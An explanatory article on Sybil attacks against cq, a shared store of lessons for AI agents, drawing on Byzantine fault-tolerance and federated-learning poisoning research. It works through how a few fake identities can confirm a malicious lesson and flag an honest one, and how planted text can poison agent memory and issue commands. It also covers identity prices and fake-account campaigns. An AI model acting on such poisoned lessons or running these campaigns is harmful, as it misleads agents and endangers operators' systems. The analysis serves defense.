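# Sybil contributors and what counts as one voice in a pooled agent lesson store

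## What is a pooled lesson store, and why does it count voices?

A pooled lesson store is a shared collection of short pieces of practical advice that AI agents write for one another. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, running code, reading the results and trying again. Most agents retain little between sessions, so thousands of them hit the same undocumented error and each works out the same fix on its own. With a store, the first agent to find the fix writes it down as a lesson, and later agents look it up before they start.

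An agent's operator is the person or organization that runs the agent and answers for it. One operator can start any number of copies of the same agent, and each running copy is an agent instance. The store's software can't directly detect operators or instances. It works with identities, which are the access keys, accounts, or verified organizations that it treats as separate contributors.

Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, publishes detailed documentation for one such store, an open-source project named cq. Its announcement post, *cq* (March 2026), describes the project as a Stack Overflow for agents, referring to the question-and-answer site for programmers, and uses the slogan "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." Advice that several agents have confirmed in several codebases is supposed to carry more weight than one model's best guess. The store therefore has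 to count confirmations, and the count is useful only if the store can determine what counts as one contributor.

### How an agent writes, finds and endorses a lesson

In cq, a lesson is called a "knowledge unit". Mozilla.ai's 2026 reference page *Schema* (version 0.3.1) gives the exact format. Each unit has three main prose fields: a summary of what happened, a detail field on why it matters, and an action field on what to do about it. It also has one to sixteen subject tags and a confidence score from 0 to 1, and it can include a count of confirmations and some dates. The author field is optional free text.

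The *Quickstart* guide (2026) gives an example of adding a lesson. A developer has learned that GitHub's GraphQL interface, which programs use to request data from the code-hosting site, always returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, even when a request fails. The failure appears only in a separate errors field. The developer asks a coding agent to verify this and propose it as a lesson. The agent fills in the summary, detail and action, picks tags such as "github" and "error-handling", and calls `propose`. The lesson enters the store with a confidence of 0.5.

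Agents read lessons from the store with `query`. Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* document (2026) gives an invented but realistic example. A developer asks for an integration with the payment company Stripe, and the instructions installed with cq tell the agent to query before it writes any code. The software searches the store on the developer's machine, finds nothing, and then asks a remote server. The server returns one lesson, with a confidence of 0.94: when a client sends too many requests, Stripe replies with a success code and puts the error in the message body. The agent then writes the right error handling on its first attempt.

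After using a lesson, an agent can call `confirm` if the advice proved correct, or `flag` if it was wrong, out of date or a duplicate. A confirmation is cq's version of an endorsement, a recorded statement by an identity that a lesson is correct or worked. Flagging takes more effort than confirming because a flag must state a reason, while a confirm request contains only the lesson's identifier, with no account of what the agent tried or what happened.

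### Three tiers, and a commons that outsiders can only read

Which agents can read a lesson depends on the tier where it is stored. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), the draft proposal behind cq, describes three tiers. The local tier holds one agent's lessons on one machine. The next is an organization's store, which all of a company's agents share, and the last is a global commons that any agent can query. The software now labels these tiers local, private and public. According to the *Plugin* page (2026), every client that can reach the same server can see even a private lesson.

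In Wilson's design, people review lessons as they move between tiers. A company's lesson passes an internal reviewer before it reaches the company store and a second review before it reaches the commons. A contributor without a company can nominate a lesson directly for the commons, subject to automated filters and community review. Wilson acknowledges that reviewers can judge whether a lesson looks correct, general and safe, but can't recreate the conditions in which the agent observed it. For many lessons, reports from agents that later tried the advice are therefore the only evidence from practice the store will ever have.

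Much of this exists only in the design documents. The Commonplace project, which maintains a knowledge base on working with agents, reviewed the source code in 2026 in a piece also titled *cq*. It found that the code does implement the approval gate for team stores, so a new lesson waits in a queue and no query returns it until a reviewer approves it. It did not find the identity system or the defenses against poisoned lessons that the documents describe. In that version, trust depended on human review, access keys, flags and simple arithmetic.

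The global commons opened in June 2026 as part of a hosted service, which Mozilla.ai announced in *cq exchange* (2026). Users signed in with a GitHub or Google account, got a private space for their own lessons, and could generate time-limited keys for their agents. They could query the commons, but only Mozilla.ai could nominate lessons for it or add them. On November 22, 2026, the project's *Introduction* page still described a commons that users could read and Mozilla.ai was seeding, and it listed community nominations and shared spaces for organizations as plans.

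A stranger with a thousand GitHub accounts gains nothing in cq's commons today, because none of those accounts can write to it. False contributors will become a problem there when Mozilla.ai opens the commons, as it intends to. They are already a problem for anyone who runs cq's server for a group whose members don't all know each other.

### What one confirmation changes

A new lesson starts with a score of 0.5. Each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15, but the score always stays between 0 and 1. *Schema* lists these constants, and the Commonplace review of *cq* found that it implements confirmation and flagging with the same two values.

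Five confirmations therefore raise a lesson from its starting score to the maximum of 1.0. A lesson confirmed by 800 agents has the same score as one confirmed by five. Their confirmation counts still differ, but the ranking uses the score.

According to the same review, cq's local search ranks results by relevance multiplied by confidence. Relevance is 0.55 times the overlap between the query's tags and the lesson's tags, plus 0.15 each for a match on programming language, framework and pattern. A new lesson that matches a query perfectly has a relevance of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.5, so it scores 0.50. A lesson that matches on tags alone has a relevance of 0.55, but five confirmations raise its confidence to 1.0, so it scores 0.55 and ranks higher. A query returns five results unless the agent asks for more, so in a crowded subject a few confirmations can decide whether agents see a lesson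 at all.

In *Schema*, the record of a lesson holds the number of confirmations but not a list of who gave them, and the page has no rule against confirming twice. A server could still tell confirmers apart by the access key in each request. But two keys may not mean two voices, since one account can generate keys for several agents.

### How one bad lesson reaches many agents

Unlike a wrong answer in an ordinary chat, which misleads one user, a wrong lesson stays in the store and may reach any agent that queries the subject, including agents whose operators have never heard of the contributor. The lesson goes straight into the agent's working context, next to its instructions. Language models process both as one stream of text with no hard boundary between data and commands, so a lesson can give the agent false advice or, worse, act as a command.

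An attacker doesn't need an account. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, studied attackers who only plant text in web pages, emails, documents or tool output that an agent will read. They counted an attack as successful when the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ended up in the agent's long-term memory. Attacks succeeded about half the time on average across two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. One successful write is enough because the agent later retrieves the entry as its own trusted knowledge.

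They excluded memories that several users share, so their numbers measure how bad text gets into one agent's memory, not how it spreads to others. The spread is a fairly safe inference from how a pooled store works. An honest agent can read a poisoned page and propose a lesson from it under its honest operator's account, and a reviewer who can't rerun the session approves the lesson because it seems plausible.

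Using the lesson won't reliably expose the mistake either. Suppose a lesson recommends a software package that does its job but also leaks passwords. The task succeeds, the agent sees no error, and it confirms the lesson in good faith. Dash and colleagues describe a similar loop inside a single agent that refines its own written procedures. The agent treats every step that ran without an error as validated, including malicious steps, and builds later versions around them. cq's installed instructions tell agents to treat a lesson's advice as a starting point and verify it, which helps when the advice fails visibly.

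### False contributors and false endorsers

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to gain the influence of many participants in a system. John Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, named and analyzed the attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), taking the name from a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files and do work for one another. Such networks rely on redundancy. A user who doesn't trust any single machine might store copies of a file on five of them, expecting at least one to be reliable. If one party secretly runs all five, the copies are no safer than a single copy. Douceur also argued that the attack is practically always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities.

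Identities are Sybil only if their common control is hidden. A company that openly runs a thousand agents under one account therefore has no Sybil identities, although one can reasonably ask whether its thousand confirmations should count a thousand times.

A lesson store can count the lessons people contribute and the endorsements they give, and false identities help an attacker differently in each case.

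Suppose five honest operators each contribute a lesson that an internal service needs a timeout of 15 seconds, and an attacker contributes one that agents should switch the timeout off. If the store goes with the majority of reports, the attacker loses five to one, but could win six to five by submitting six differently worded reports under six identities. cq has no automatic majority rule, but Wilson's design has a human reviewer do something similar. When several organizations nominate lessons that express the same idea, the reviewer merges them into one general lesson and records how many independent sources supported it. Three fake organizations submitting paraphrases of the same lesson would look like three independent sources. Using many identities also gets around limits on volume. Wilson wants software to detect when one entity contributes a disproportionate share, but an attacker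 can spread the same output over fifty accounts so that no single account does.

Endorsements are easier to fake. Suppose two lessons in a cq store have tags that match a question equally well. The honest lesson has two real confirmations. The attacker's lesson promotes a package the attacker controls. It has passed review but has no confirmations. The attacker holds five more identities, and the store accepts one confirmation or flag per identity for each lesson.

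| Step | Honest lesson | Attacker's lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| The five identities confirm the attacker's lesson | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| The same five flag the honest lesson as incorrect | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Ten short requests have reversed the order and pushed the honest lesson to the bottom of any ranking that multiplies by confidence. Honest users would first have to notice that something was wrong with the attacker's lesson, then flag it four times to bring its confidence back below 0.5. If the store doesn't enforce one confirmation per identity, the attacker can send all ten requests from a single account.

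In Wilson's design, endorsements would affect more than a lesson's rank. Frequent confirmation helps a lesson become a candidate for promotion to a higher tier, and contributors gain reputation when others confirm their lessons. Wilson requires those confirmations to be independent and to come from varied sources. The proposal's sample lesson also includes a count of contributing organizations, which the current format lacks.

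False contributions also leave more evidence than false endorsements. Each false contributor has to produce a text, which a reviewer can read and a program can compare with other texts. A false endorser produces only an identifier and a timestamp, so a defense that looks for suspicious content has almost nothing to examine.

### The same problem in federated learning

Machine-learning researchers first studied large numbers of false participants in federated learning, a way to train one model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends the current model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model a little on its own data and sends back an update, a long list of numbers specifying changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result and repeats the process. It never sees the data, so it can't check whether an update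 reflects real examples, and it relies on the honest majority to dilute a bad one. If all clients carry equal weight, an attacker who is one client in ten controls a tenth of the average, and registering ten more clients raises that share to eleven in twenty. Much of the work on resisting false contributors comes from federated learning, but it applies only in part to lesson stores. A server can measure the angle between two updates because both are vectors of the same length, whereas lessons are prose, and two confirmations of the same lesson are identical even when both are honest.

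## What happens to a limit on bad participants when identities are free?

A server that averages its clients' updates has no protection against even one bad client. Suppose nine honest clients each send the number 1, and an attacker who controls a tenth client wants the average to be −5. The attacker sends −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that if the server adds up the updates with any fixed nonzero weights, one attacker who knows the other updates can produce any result.

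Researchers responded with robust aggregation, which combines contributions so that a limited number of bad ones can't move the result far. Each method has its own limit on the number of bad participants, usually written f, out of n in total. Researchers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may do anything, including lie, stay silent or coordinate with others.

### How many bad participants each rule can take

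The simplest robust rule is the median, the middle value of a sorted list. If four honest clients report timeouts of 14, 15, 15 and 16 seconds and three attackers report 900, the median is 16, which an honest client sent. With a fourth attacker, the middle falls between 16 and 900, and the usual convention of averaging the two gives 458. As long as fewer than half the values are bad, they can't fill half the list, so the median stays within the range of the honest values. A majority vote has the same limit for the same reason. In federated learning, the server takes a separate median for each model parameter.

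Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyzed this median and the trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. For the trimmed mean, the server drops a share β of the values from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. This works if the bad share is at most β and β is below one half, because any bad value that survives the trimming then lies within the range of the honest ones. The server's operator has to choose β in advance, which requires an upper bound on the bad share. The median needs no such setting, but it still fails once half the values are bad.

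Both rules worked well in a small test. Yin and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits among 40 machines and gave two of the machines false labels, with every 0 marked as a 9, every 1 as an 8, and so on. Under plain averaging, a simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. The median kept it at 87.2% and the trimmed mean at 86.9%.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one whole update instead of treating each parameter separately. For n updates, of which at most f are bad, the server measures the squared distance from each update to the others, adds up only the n − f − 2 smallest distances, and picks the update with the lowest total. If it added up all the distances, two attackers could cooperate. One would send an enormous update that drags the center of the group far away, and the other would send an update at the new center and be selected. At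 most f of an update's n − f − 2 nearest neighbors are bad, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2 so that this number is at least one. A bad update can then be selected only if it is fairly close to honest ones.

The strictest limit applies when there is no central server and the participants must reach the same decision by sending one another messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that, without unforgeable signatures on messages, tolerating f bad participants takes at least 3f + 1 participants in total. In its example, a commander sends orders to two lieutenants. The first receives the order "attack", but the second reports that the commander told him "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and no rule for what to do next is right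 in both cases.

Signatures don't remove the limit when network delays are unpredictable. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explain why by counting replies. If f of n participants are bad, a participant can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the bad ones may never answer. But the f that haven't answered may be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies that arrived are bad. The other n − 2f replies are honest and must outnumber the bad ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

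A lesson store on one company's server avoids this last problem because the server holds the only list of endorsements, so nobody needs to agree on what the list contains. The limit on bad participants in a majority vote is then one half. If several organizations each kept a copy of the store and trusted no central server, the limit would be one third.

### The limit counts identities

In all these formulas, f is the number of misbehaving keys, accounts or machines. Six conspirators with one account each and one person with six accounts give the same f. The difference hardly matters if the participants are servers that one organization set up. Castro and Liskov assume that participants fail independently, and they say that under attack this requires each machine to run different software and have a different root password and administrator. An open store can't impose these requirements on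 strangers.

A short calculation gives the number of Sybil identities that breaks a rule. Let h be the number of honest contributors, s the number of Sybil identities, and a the bad share at which the rule's guarantee ends. The Sybil identities make up s/(h + s) of the total. Setting this equal to a gives s = a(h + s), and therefore

s = ah/(1 − a).

For a majority vote, a is one half, so s = h and the attacker needs as many identities as there are honest contributors. For Byzantine agreement, a is one third, so s = h/2. The table shows the smallest whole number of Sybil identities that violates each rule's condition.

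| Rule | Condition | 10 honest contributors | 1,000 honest contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median or majority vote | f less than n/2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Krum | n greater than 2f + 2 | 8 | 998 |
| Byzantine agreement | n at least 3f + 1 | 5 | 500 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10% at each end | f at most n/10 | 2 | 112 |

If every identity belonged to a different person, the numbers in the last column would be reassuring, since few attackers can recruit 500 accomplices. When identities are free, an attacker only needs a script that registers 500 accounts. Adding honest members raises the number of accounts the attacker needs only in proportion, and how hard that number is to reach depends entirely on how hard it is to get one identity.

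The operator also has to set f or β before training, while the attacker can keep registering identities afterward. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh tested this in *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020) with ten honest clients and five Sybil clients. The server used Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that discards the f most distant updates and averages the rest, with f set to 2. The five Sybils could keep training from settling for as long as the attacker wanted. With 15 clients, Krum's condition permits an f of up to 6, and Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum did stop the attack when f was larger than the number of Sybils. But an operator who always sets f to the maximum discards many honest updates when nobody is attacking.

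Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, ran a more realistic version of the test. They divided real hospital records among ten simulated hospitals, which jointly trained a model to predict whether a patient would die in the hospital, and then added growing numbers of Sybil participants. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean worked while the Sybils were a minority, but all three failed once half the participants were Sybils that trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose updates look alike, caught Sybils that sent similar updates but missed ones whose updates the attacker had varied.

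Admitting only hospitals with a credential from a licensing authority kept performance normal even with 60% Sybils, because the Sybils never got in. It didn't protect against licensed hospitals that reversed their own labels. Combining credentials with the median protected against both attacks, so the limits in the table seem useful once something else has tied identities to real parties. Many designs still assume this has been done. *FIDELIS* (2025), a blockchain-based defense against poisoned updates, assumes that malicious clients aren't a majority.

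### Why the store can't just check

The natural response is to have the store check whether two identities belong to the same party. Douceur asked in 2002 whether a computer could do this without an authority that vouches for identities. His model favors the defender by assuming that messages always arrive and that nobody can flood the network or break the cryptography. A participant can either test newcomers directly or accept those vouched for by identities it has already accepted.

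To test newcomers directly, the participant has to set a task that two parties could complete but one couldn't. Douceur's example is a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve and almost none to check, sent to every identity at the same moment. Someone with one computer and two identities would run out of time before solving both.

Requiring a computational puzzle for each identity fails in two ways. First, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle has to be easy enough for a laptop, anyone who rents the power of 500 laptops gets 500 identities. Second, the test only works if everyone takes it at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle, register, and use the same computer to solve the next. Ordinary websites register users one at a time, so a puzzle at sign-up slows an attacker down but doesn't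 limit how many identities they can eventually create.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs q existing identities to vouch for it, an attacker who already holds q identities can admit as many more as they like. Even an attacker with the resources for only one identity can gain many if honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker presents a different identity to each group of q honest participants, and each group vouches for the identity it tested. With 10,000 honest participants and q = 5, the attacker gets 2,000 identities.

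Douceur concluded that identities can be kept distinct without an authority only if all participants have nearly the same resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are bad participants in the whole system. He thought no large system could meet these conditions.

He also worked out that if a system tolerates a share φ of bad identities and each bad party can present g identities, the system tolerates only a share of about φ/g of bad parties. With a limit of one third and ten identities each, that is about 3%. The exact figure is 4.8%, because the extra identities also enlarge the total. For example, 50 attackers with ten identities each, alongside 1,000 honest contributors, hold one third of all identities but make up 4.8% of the parties.

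A hosted lesson store may still have some defense, because its operator can act as the identity authority or rely on an outside one. The hosted version of cq, for example, has users sign in through GitHub or Google. Signing in shows that someone controls an account, but not that they have only one. Douceur warned that systems relying on another party's identity scheme can lose their protection through changes unrelated to them. His example was a storage network that identified machines partly by internet address. A proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have undermined this protection.

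### What fake clients did to a training run

Before 2022, most attacks on federated learning assumed that the attacker had broken into real clients and could use their data. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, studied an attacker who registers fake clients instead. This attacker has no training data, doesn't know how the server combines updates, and sees only the current model, which the server sends to clients in each round.

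The method is simple. The attacker picks a "base model" with random parameters w′, which does no better than guessing. In each round, with the current model at w, every fake client sends the update

λ(w′ − w),

which points from the current model toward the useless one. The factor λ, one million in most of the experiments, makes the update enormous. All fake clients push toward the same target in every round, so their effects accumulate.

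Cao and Gong ran the attack on three datasets with 1,000 genuine clients and repeated each experiment 20 times. Under plain averaging, ten fake clients reduced the model to random guessing. Under the robust rules, the model did better but still lost much of its accuracy. On Purchase, a dataset in which the model sorts shoppers into 100 types, 100 fake clients cut accuracy by 32% under the trimmed mean, and 250 cut it by 49%. Two cruder attacks, one that sent random noise and one that tried to reverse the previous round's progress, cut it by at most 4% with 100 fake clients. Cao and Gong report 100 and 250 fake clients as 10% and 25% because they divide by the number of genuine clients, but these are 9% and 20% of all clients.

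Both shares are far below one half, and Cao and Gong assumed that the server knew exactly how many clients were fake and trimmed that number of values from each end. The trimmed mean's condition therefore held, but the model still got much worse, probably because trimming is symmetric. If 100 fake values sit at the top of the list, the server drops them along with the 100 lowest honest values. The remaining 900 are all honest, but their average is shifted in the direction the attacker wants. The shift is slight in any one round, but training on Purchase took 500 rounds, and the shift was always toward the same target. Yin and colleagues had proved that, for a broad class of problems, every rule leaves some error of this kind, which grows in proportion to the share of bad participants.

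Two other defenses didn't help much. The server can shrink every update that exceeds a maximum length, which takes away the advantage of a huge λ. On a set of clothing images, this raised accuracy under attack to 68% at best, compared with 85% without an attack, and a stricter maximum also damaged honest updates. The server can also choose a random subset of clients for each round. The attack worked about as well when the server chose 1% of clients as when it used all of them, because a random subset contains about the same share of fakes as the whole.

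*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) says this attack requires the least knowledge and ability. A survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), cites a code example in which two Sybil clients were enough to drastically corrupt a model.

### Are large malicious shares realistic?

Cao and Gong were responding to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which argued that federated learning is much safer in practice than the research suggested. Two of its four authors worked at Google, and its main example was Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations. Published attacks often assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of clients, which for Gboard would be 250 million phones. At the paper's assumed price of roughly $25 per device, buying them would cost more than $6 billion.

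The attacker would also have to break into each phone's software, avoid malware detection, and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do this could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing advertising fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore think an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients when only tampering with the data on each device, and at most 0.01% when controlling the updates each device sends.

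At those shares the attacks did limited damage. In the worst results, attackers controlled the updates of 0.01% of clients and the server used plain averaging. Accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.4% on Purchase and from 83.4% to 73.4% on a set of handwritten characters. Plain averaging is hard to call robust after losses of that size, but simple defenses prevented most of them. When the server used a robust rule, even 1% malicious clients usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

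The disagreement stems mostly from Shejwalkar and colleagues' explicit assumption that production systems already have adequate protection against Sybil attacks. They write that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. Cao and Gong reply that emulators, programs that imitate a phone on an ordinary computer, let one machine pose as many clients for far less than the cost of breaking into real phones. The two sets of measurements are compatible, since Shejwalkar and colleagues show that a tiny malicious share does little harm to a defended system, while Cao and Gong show that a moderate share does a lot.

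The size of the system also matters, and Shejwalkar and colleagues have the stronger argument for one as large as Gboard. Cao and Gong needed 100 fake clients against 1,000 genuine ones. The same proportion for Gboard would be 100 million emulated phones, which would be expensive. *XFED* (2026) takes a position between the two. It repeats an estimate that coordinated attacks typically need to compromise about 20% of clients, and it accepts that emulators make fake clients cheap but adds that identity checks can limit them.

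An open lesson store looks much more like Cao and Gong's setting than Gboard's. A phone is a physical device, so its manufacturer can build in ways to check that it is genuine. Genuine and fake contributors to a lesson store are both programs running on somebody's laptop or rented server, so there is no emulator to detect. A new store may also have only a few thousand members, while Gboard has a billion.

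The argument about motive doesn't apply to a lesson store either. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to make a keyboard's predictions slightly worse, and they reasonably doubt that anyone would waste a botnet on that. A false lesson can lead agents to install a package that steals passwords, so someone who wants stolen logins has a reason to attack the store.

Their argument does hold for private stores. They separately considered federated learning among a small number of banks or hospitals, and thought serious attacks were unlikely because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software. A company's internal lesson store, or one that a few companies share under contract, is much like this. An operator can still make mistakes or have a compromised agent, but can't easily pose as 50 operators.

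### A handful of endorsers decides each lesson

So far the malicious share has meant the share of all participants who are malicious. That is the right measure for a training round, where every selected client sends a value for every parameter and each honest client dilutes each bad one. In a lesson store, members choose which lessons to endorse. An honest member has reason to endorse only the lessons their agents have used, so on most lessons nearly all honest members give no endorsement.

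Suppose a store has 10,000 honest members, and one of its lessons covers an obscure bug in the date field of a payroll file format. Five members' agents have run into the bug, and all five members endorse the correct fix. The store adopts whichever fix has more endorsements, and an attacker wants a harmful one to win.

| | Whole store | This lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Honest voices | 10,000 | 5 |
| Sybil identities needed to reach one third | 5,000 | 3 |
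| Sybil identities needed to reach one half | 10,000 | 5 |
| Share held by six Sybil identities | 0.06% | 55% |

Six Sybil identities are enough to outvote the five honest endorsers. An operator monitoring the whole store would find that more than 99.9% of its members were honest and might conclude that it was well within every limit in the literature. Even the 0.1% ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic would allow ten Sybil identities here, twice the number of honest endorsers.

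The attacker can also reuse the same six identities on other lessons. Unless the store restricts this, those identities can outvote the honest members on every lesson that has five or fewer honest endorsers.

Growth offers only limited protection. If the store doubled to 20,000 members, the payroll lesson would probably have about ten honest endorsers instead of five, but the new members would also add obscure lessons of their own, each with only a few endorsements. A lesson that 3,000 honest members have endorsed is about as hard to overturn as the federated learning results suggest, and an attacker has no reason to try. The store is also most useful for obscure lessons, since a language model can probably produce the common fixes without it.

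Many stores don't hold a vote between competing lessons. In cq, five confirmations take a new lesson to the maximum score, and members who have never used the lesson have no effect on that score. An attacker therefore needs five identities to get a lesson to the maximum, whether the store has ten members or 10,000.

The formula for s also assumes that the honest contributors all agree. When they don't, the attacker needs only enough identities to make up the difference. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in their own protocol, which lets a committee of AI agents issue a signed verdict on a claim. Eight honest agents voted five to three for "insufficient evidence" over "support". Two malicious agents then voted "support", tying the vote, and the protocol's published tie-break rule favored "support". The protocol therefore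 issued a valid certificate for the verdict that most honest agents had rejected. Two bad agents out of ten is within the limit for Byzantine agreement, which allows up to three. Xu and colleagues fixed the flaw by requiring the winning side to lead by at least one vote.

Lamport and colleagues noticed that a few traitors can tip a closely divided vote, but this didn't trouble them because neither plan can be called bad if loyal generals are almost evenly split between attacking and retreating. That reasoning doesn't apply to lessons. Honest agents can be split over a fix because half of them tested it on an older version of the software, and the fix may be plainly wrong for the other half.

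A store could try to restore the protection of the larger number by asking randomly chosen members to judge each lesson, much as a training server chooses random clients. In the payroll example, with six Sybil identities in the store, a random panel of 100 members would contain on average 0.06 Sybil identities and 0.05 members who had ever encountered the bug. Nearly every panel would therefore consist of 100 honest people who had never encountered the bug and would judge the lesson by whether it sounds right.

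## What does a false identity cost, and can a store raise the price?

Six Sybil identities can outvote the five honest members who endorsed the payroll fix. If the store verifies each account with a text message to an American phone number, an attacker can buy all six verifications for about $1.56. The protection a store gets from a limit on bad participants therefore depends on what it accepts as an identity and how much each additional identity costs. The store can try to raise that price, but honest newcomers usually have to pay it too.

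### Keys, phone numbers, people and companies

An access key for one more agent usually costs nothing. Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, became popular in January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the site's database open to anyone on the internet and counted its records (*Hacking Moltbook*, 2026). The 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not limit how fast agents could be registered, so a simple loop could have added millions more.

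Even the smaller number may overstate how many people were involved, because the owner records contained email addresses and X account names, and one person can have several of both. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the agents were distributed, since most owners may have had one agent while a handful had a hundred thousand each.

Many sites ask for an email address and also text a code to the user's phone. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) introduced an index of the cost of getting around this phone check. Vendors keep banks of SIM cards, the chips that link a phone to its number, and sell the codes that arrive on them. The researchers identified 17 vendors, concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic, and used four at a time to track prices for more than 500 platforms. The figures below are averages for the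 year to July 2025, and the costs of larger purchases are calculated from them.

| Country of the phone number | One verification | Six identities | 1,000 identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $29.58 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $19.44 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $1.56 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.60 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.48 | $80 |

Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called these costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post. But paying the listed price does not always get the buyer a working account. When the team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts, a 26-cent verification that worked 21% of the time would cost about $1.24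 per verified account.

False identities are expensive in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo identification. A store benefits from those rules only if it refuses numbers from cheaper countries. The Cambridge team found that accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the phone number and therefore its country, cost $1.02 and $0.89 on average worldwide. Accounts on X and Instagram, where they can't, cost 10 cents. Readers of a lesson don't see its contributor's phone number, so an attacker can buy numbers from the cheapest country.

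Prices for a verified person are harder to find. *Knowledge Transfer* (2022), a post by a departing leader of GitcoinDAO, proposes a way to express them. GitcoinDAO is an online organization that runs crowdfunding rounds in which a shared pool tops up small donations. The top-up assumes that each donor is a different person, so false donors can drain the pool. The post measures an identity by its "cost of forgery", the dollars it would take to fake. In its example, a Twitter account adds 10 cents, membership in a network whose users vouch for one another adds $10, and a place in a registry of verified people adds $100, for a total of $110.10. These figures are illustrative, not market prices, although the guess for Twitter matches what the Cambridge index later recorded for X.

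A registered company costs more than a phone number, but not dramatically more. Companies House, the British company registry, raised its online registration fee from £12 to £50 in May 2024. An attacker would also need an address, a director and some time.

### Accounts by the thousand

Some businesses already sell false identities in bulk, so attackers don't have to assemble thousands of them one at a time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, encountered this when Chinese laboratories collected large numbers of Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers with networks of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind three such campaigns. One reseller ran more than 20,000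 at the same time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers, which made the pattern harder to see.

In a June 2026 letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic made a further accusation, linking nearly 25,000 fake accounts to Alibaba, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* (2026). Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba used, a network of 5,380 that carried Moonshot's requests, more than 1,500 accounts for Xiaomi, and 273 that Zhipu rotated through in ten days.

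Anthropic produced these counts by looking for accounts that shared IP addresses, payment methods, timing or details in their requests. The counts leave out any account that Anthropic failed to link to a campaign. The company also made the attributions itself, and it competes with the laboratories it accuses.

These accounts belonged to a paid service, so requiring payment hadn't kept them out. The first Alibaba pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards, and proxies that made its traffic appear to come from people's homes. Other resellers used stolen cards and stolen access keys, so somebody else paid. Bans also had a limited effect, since the traffic quickly moved to a second Alibaba pool when Anthropic closed the first.

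Access to a leading AI model is worth a lot of money, and few people would spend as much to promote a lesson. GitHub is a closer comparison because its users can give a software project a star, which is very like an endorsement, and developers often treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which every project received at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days.

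The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars. He and colleagues then removed cases in which a project had probably attracted a few fake stars without asking for them. This left 18,617 projects, which had received 3.81 million stars from about 301,000 accounts. Each account had given about 13 of these stars on average, so sellers were reusing identities. At the peak, in July 2024, one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had run a fake-star campaign.

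There is no perfect way to confirm that a GitHub star is fake. He et al. tested their method on a malware campaign that investigators had already documented, and it found 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. By January 2025, about 90% of the suspected projects and 57% of the suspected accounts had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of projects and 4% of accounts in random samples. Many of the deleted projects seem to have been malware that posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. This matters for cq because its hosted service accepts a GitHub account as an identity.

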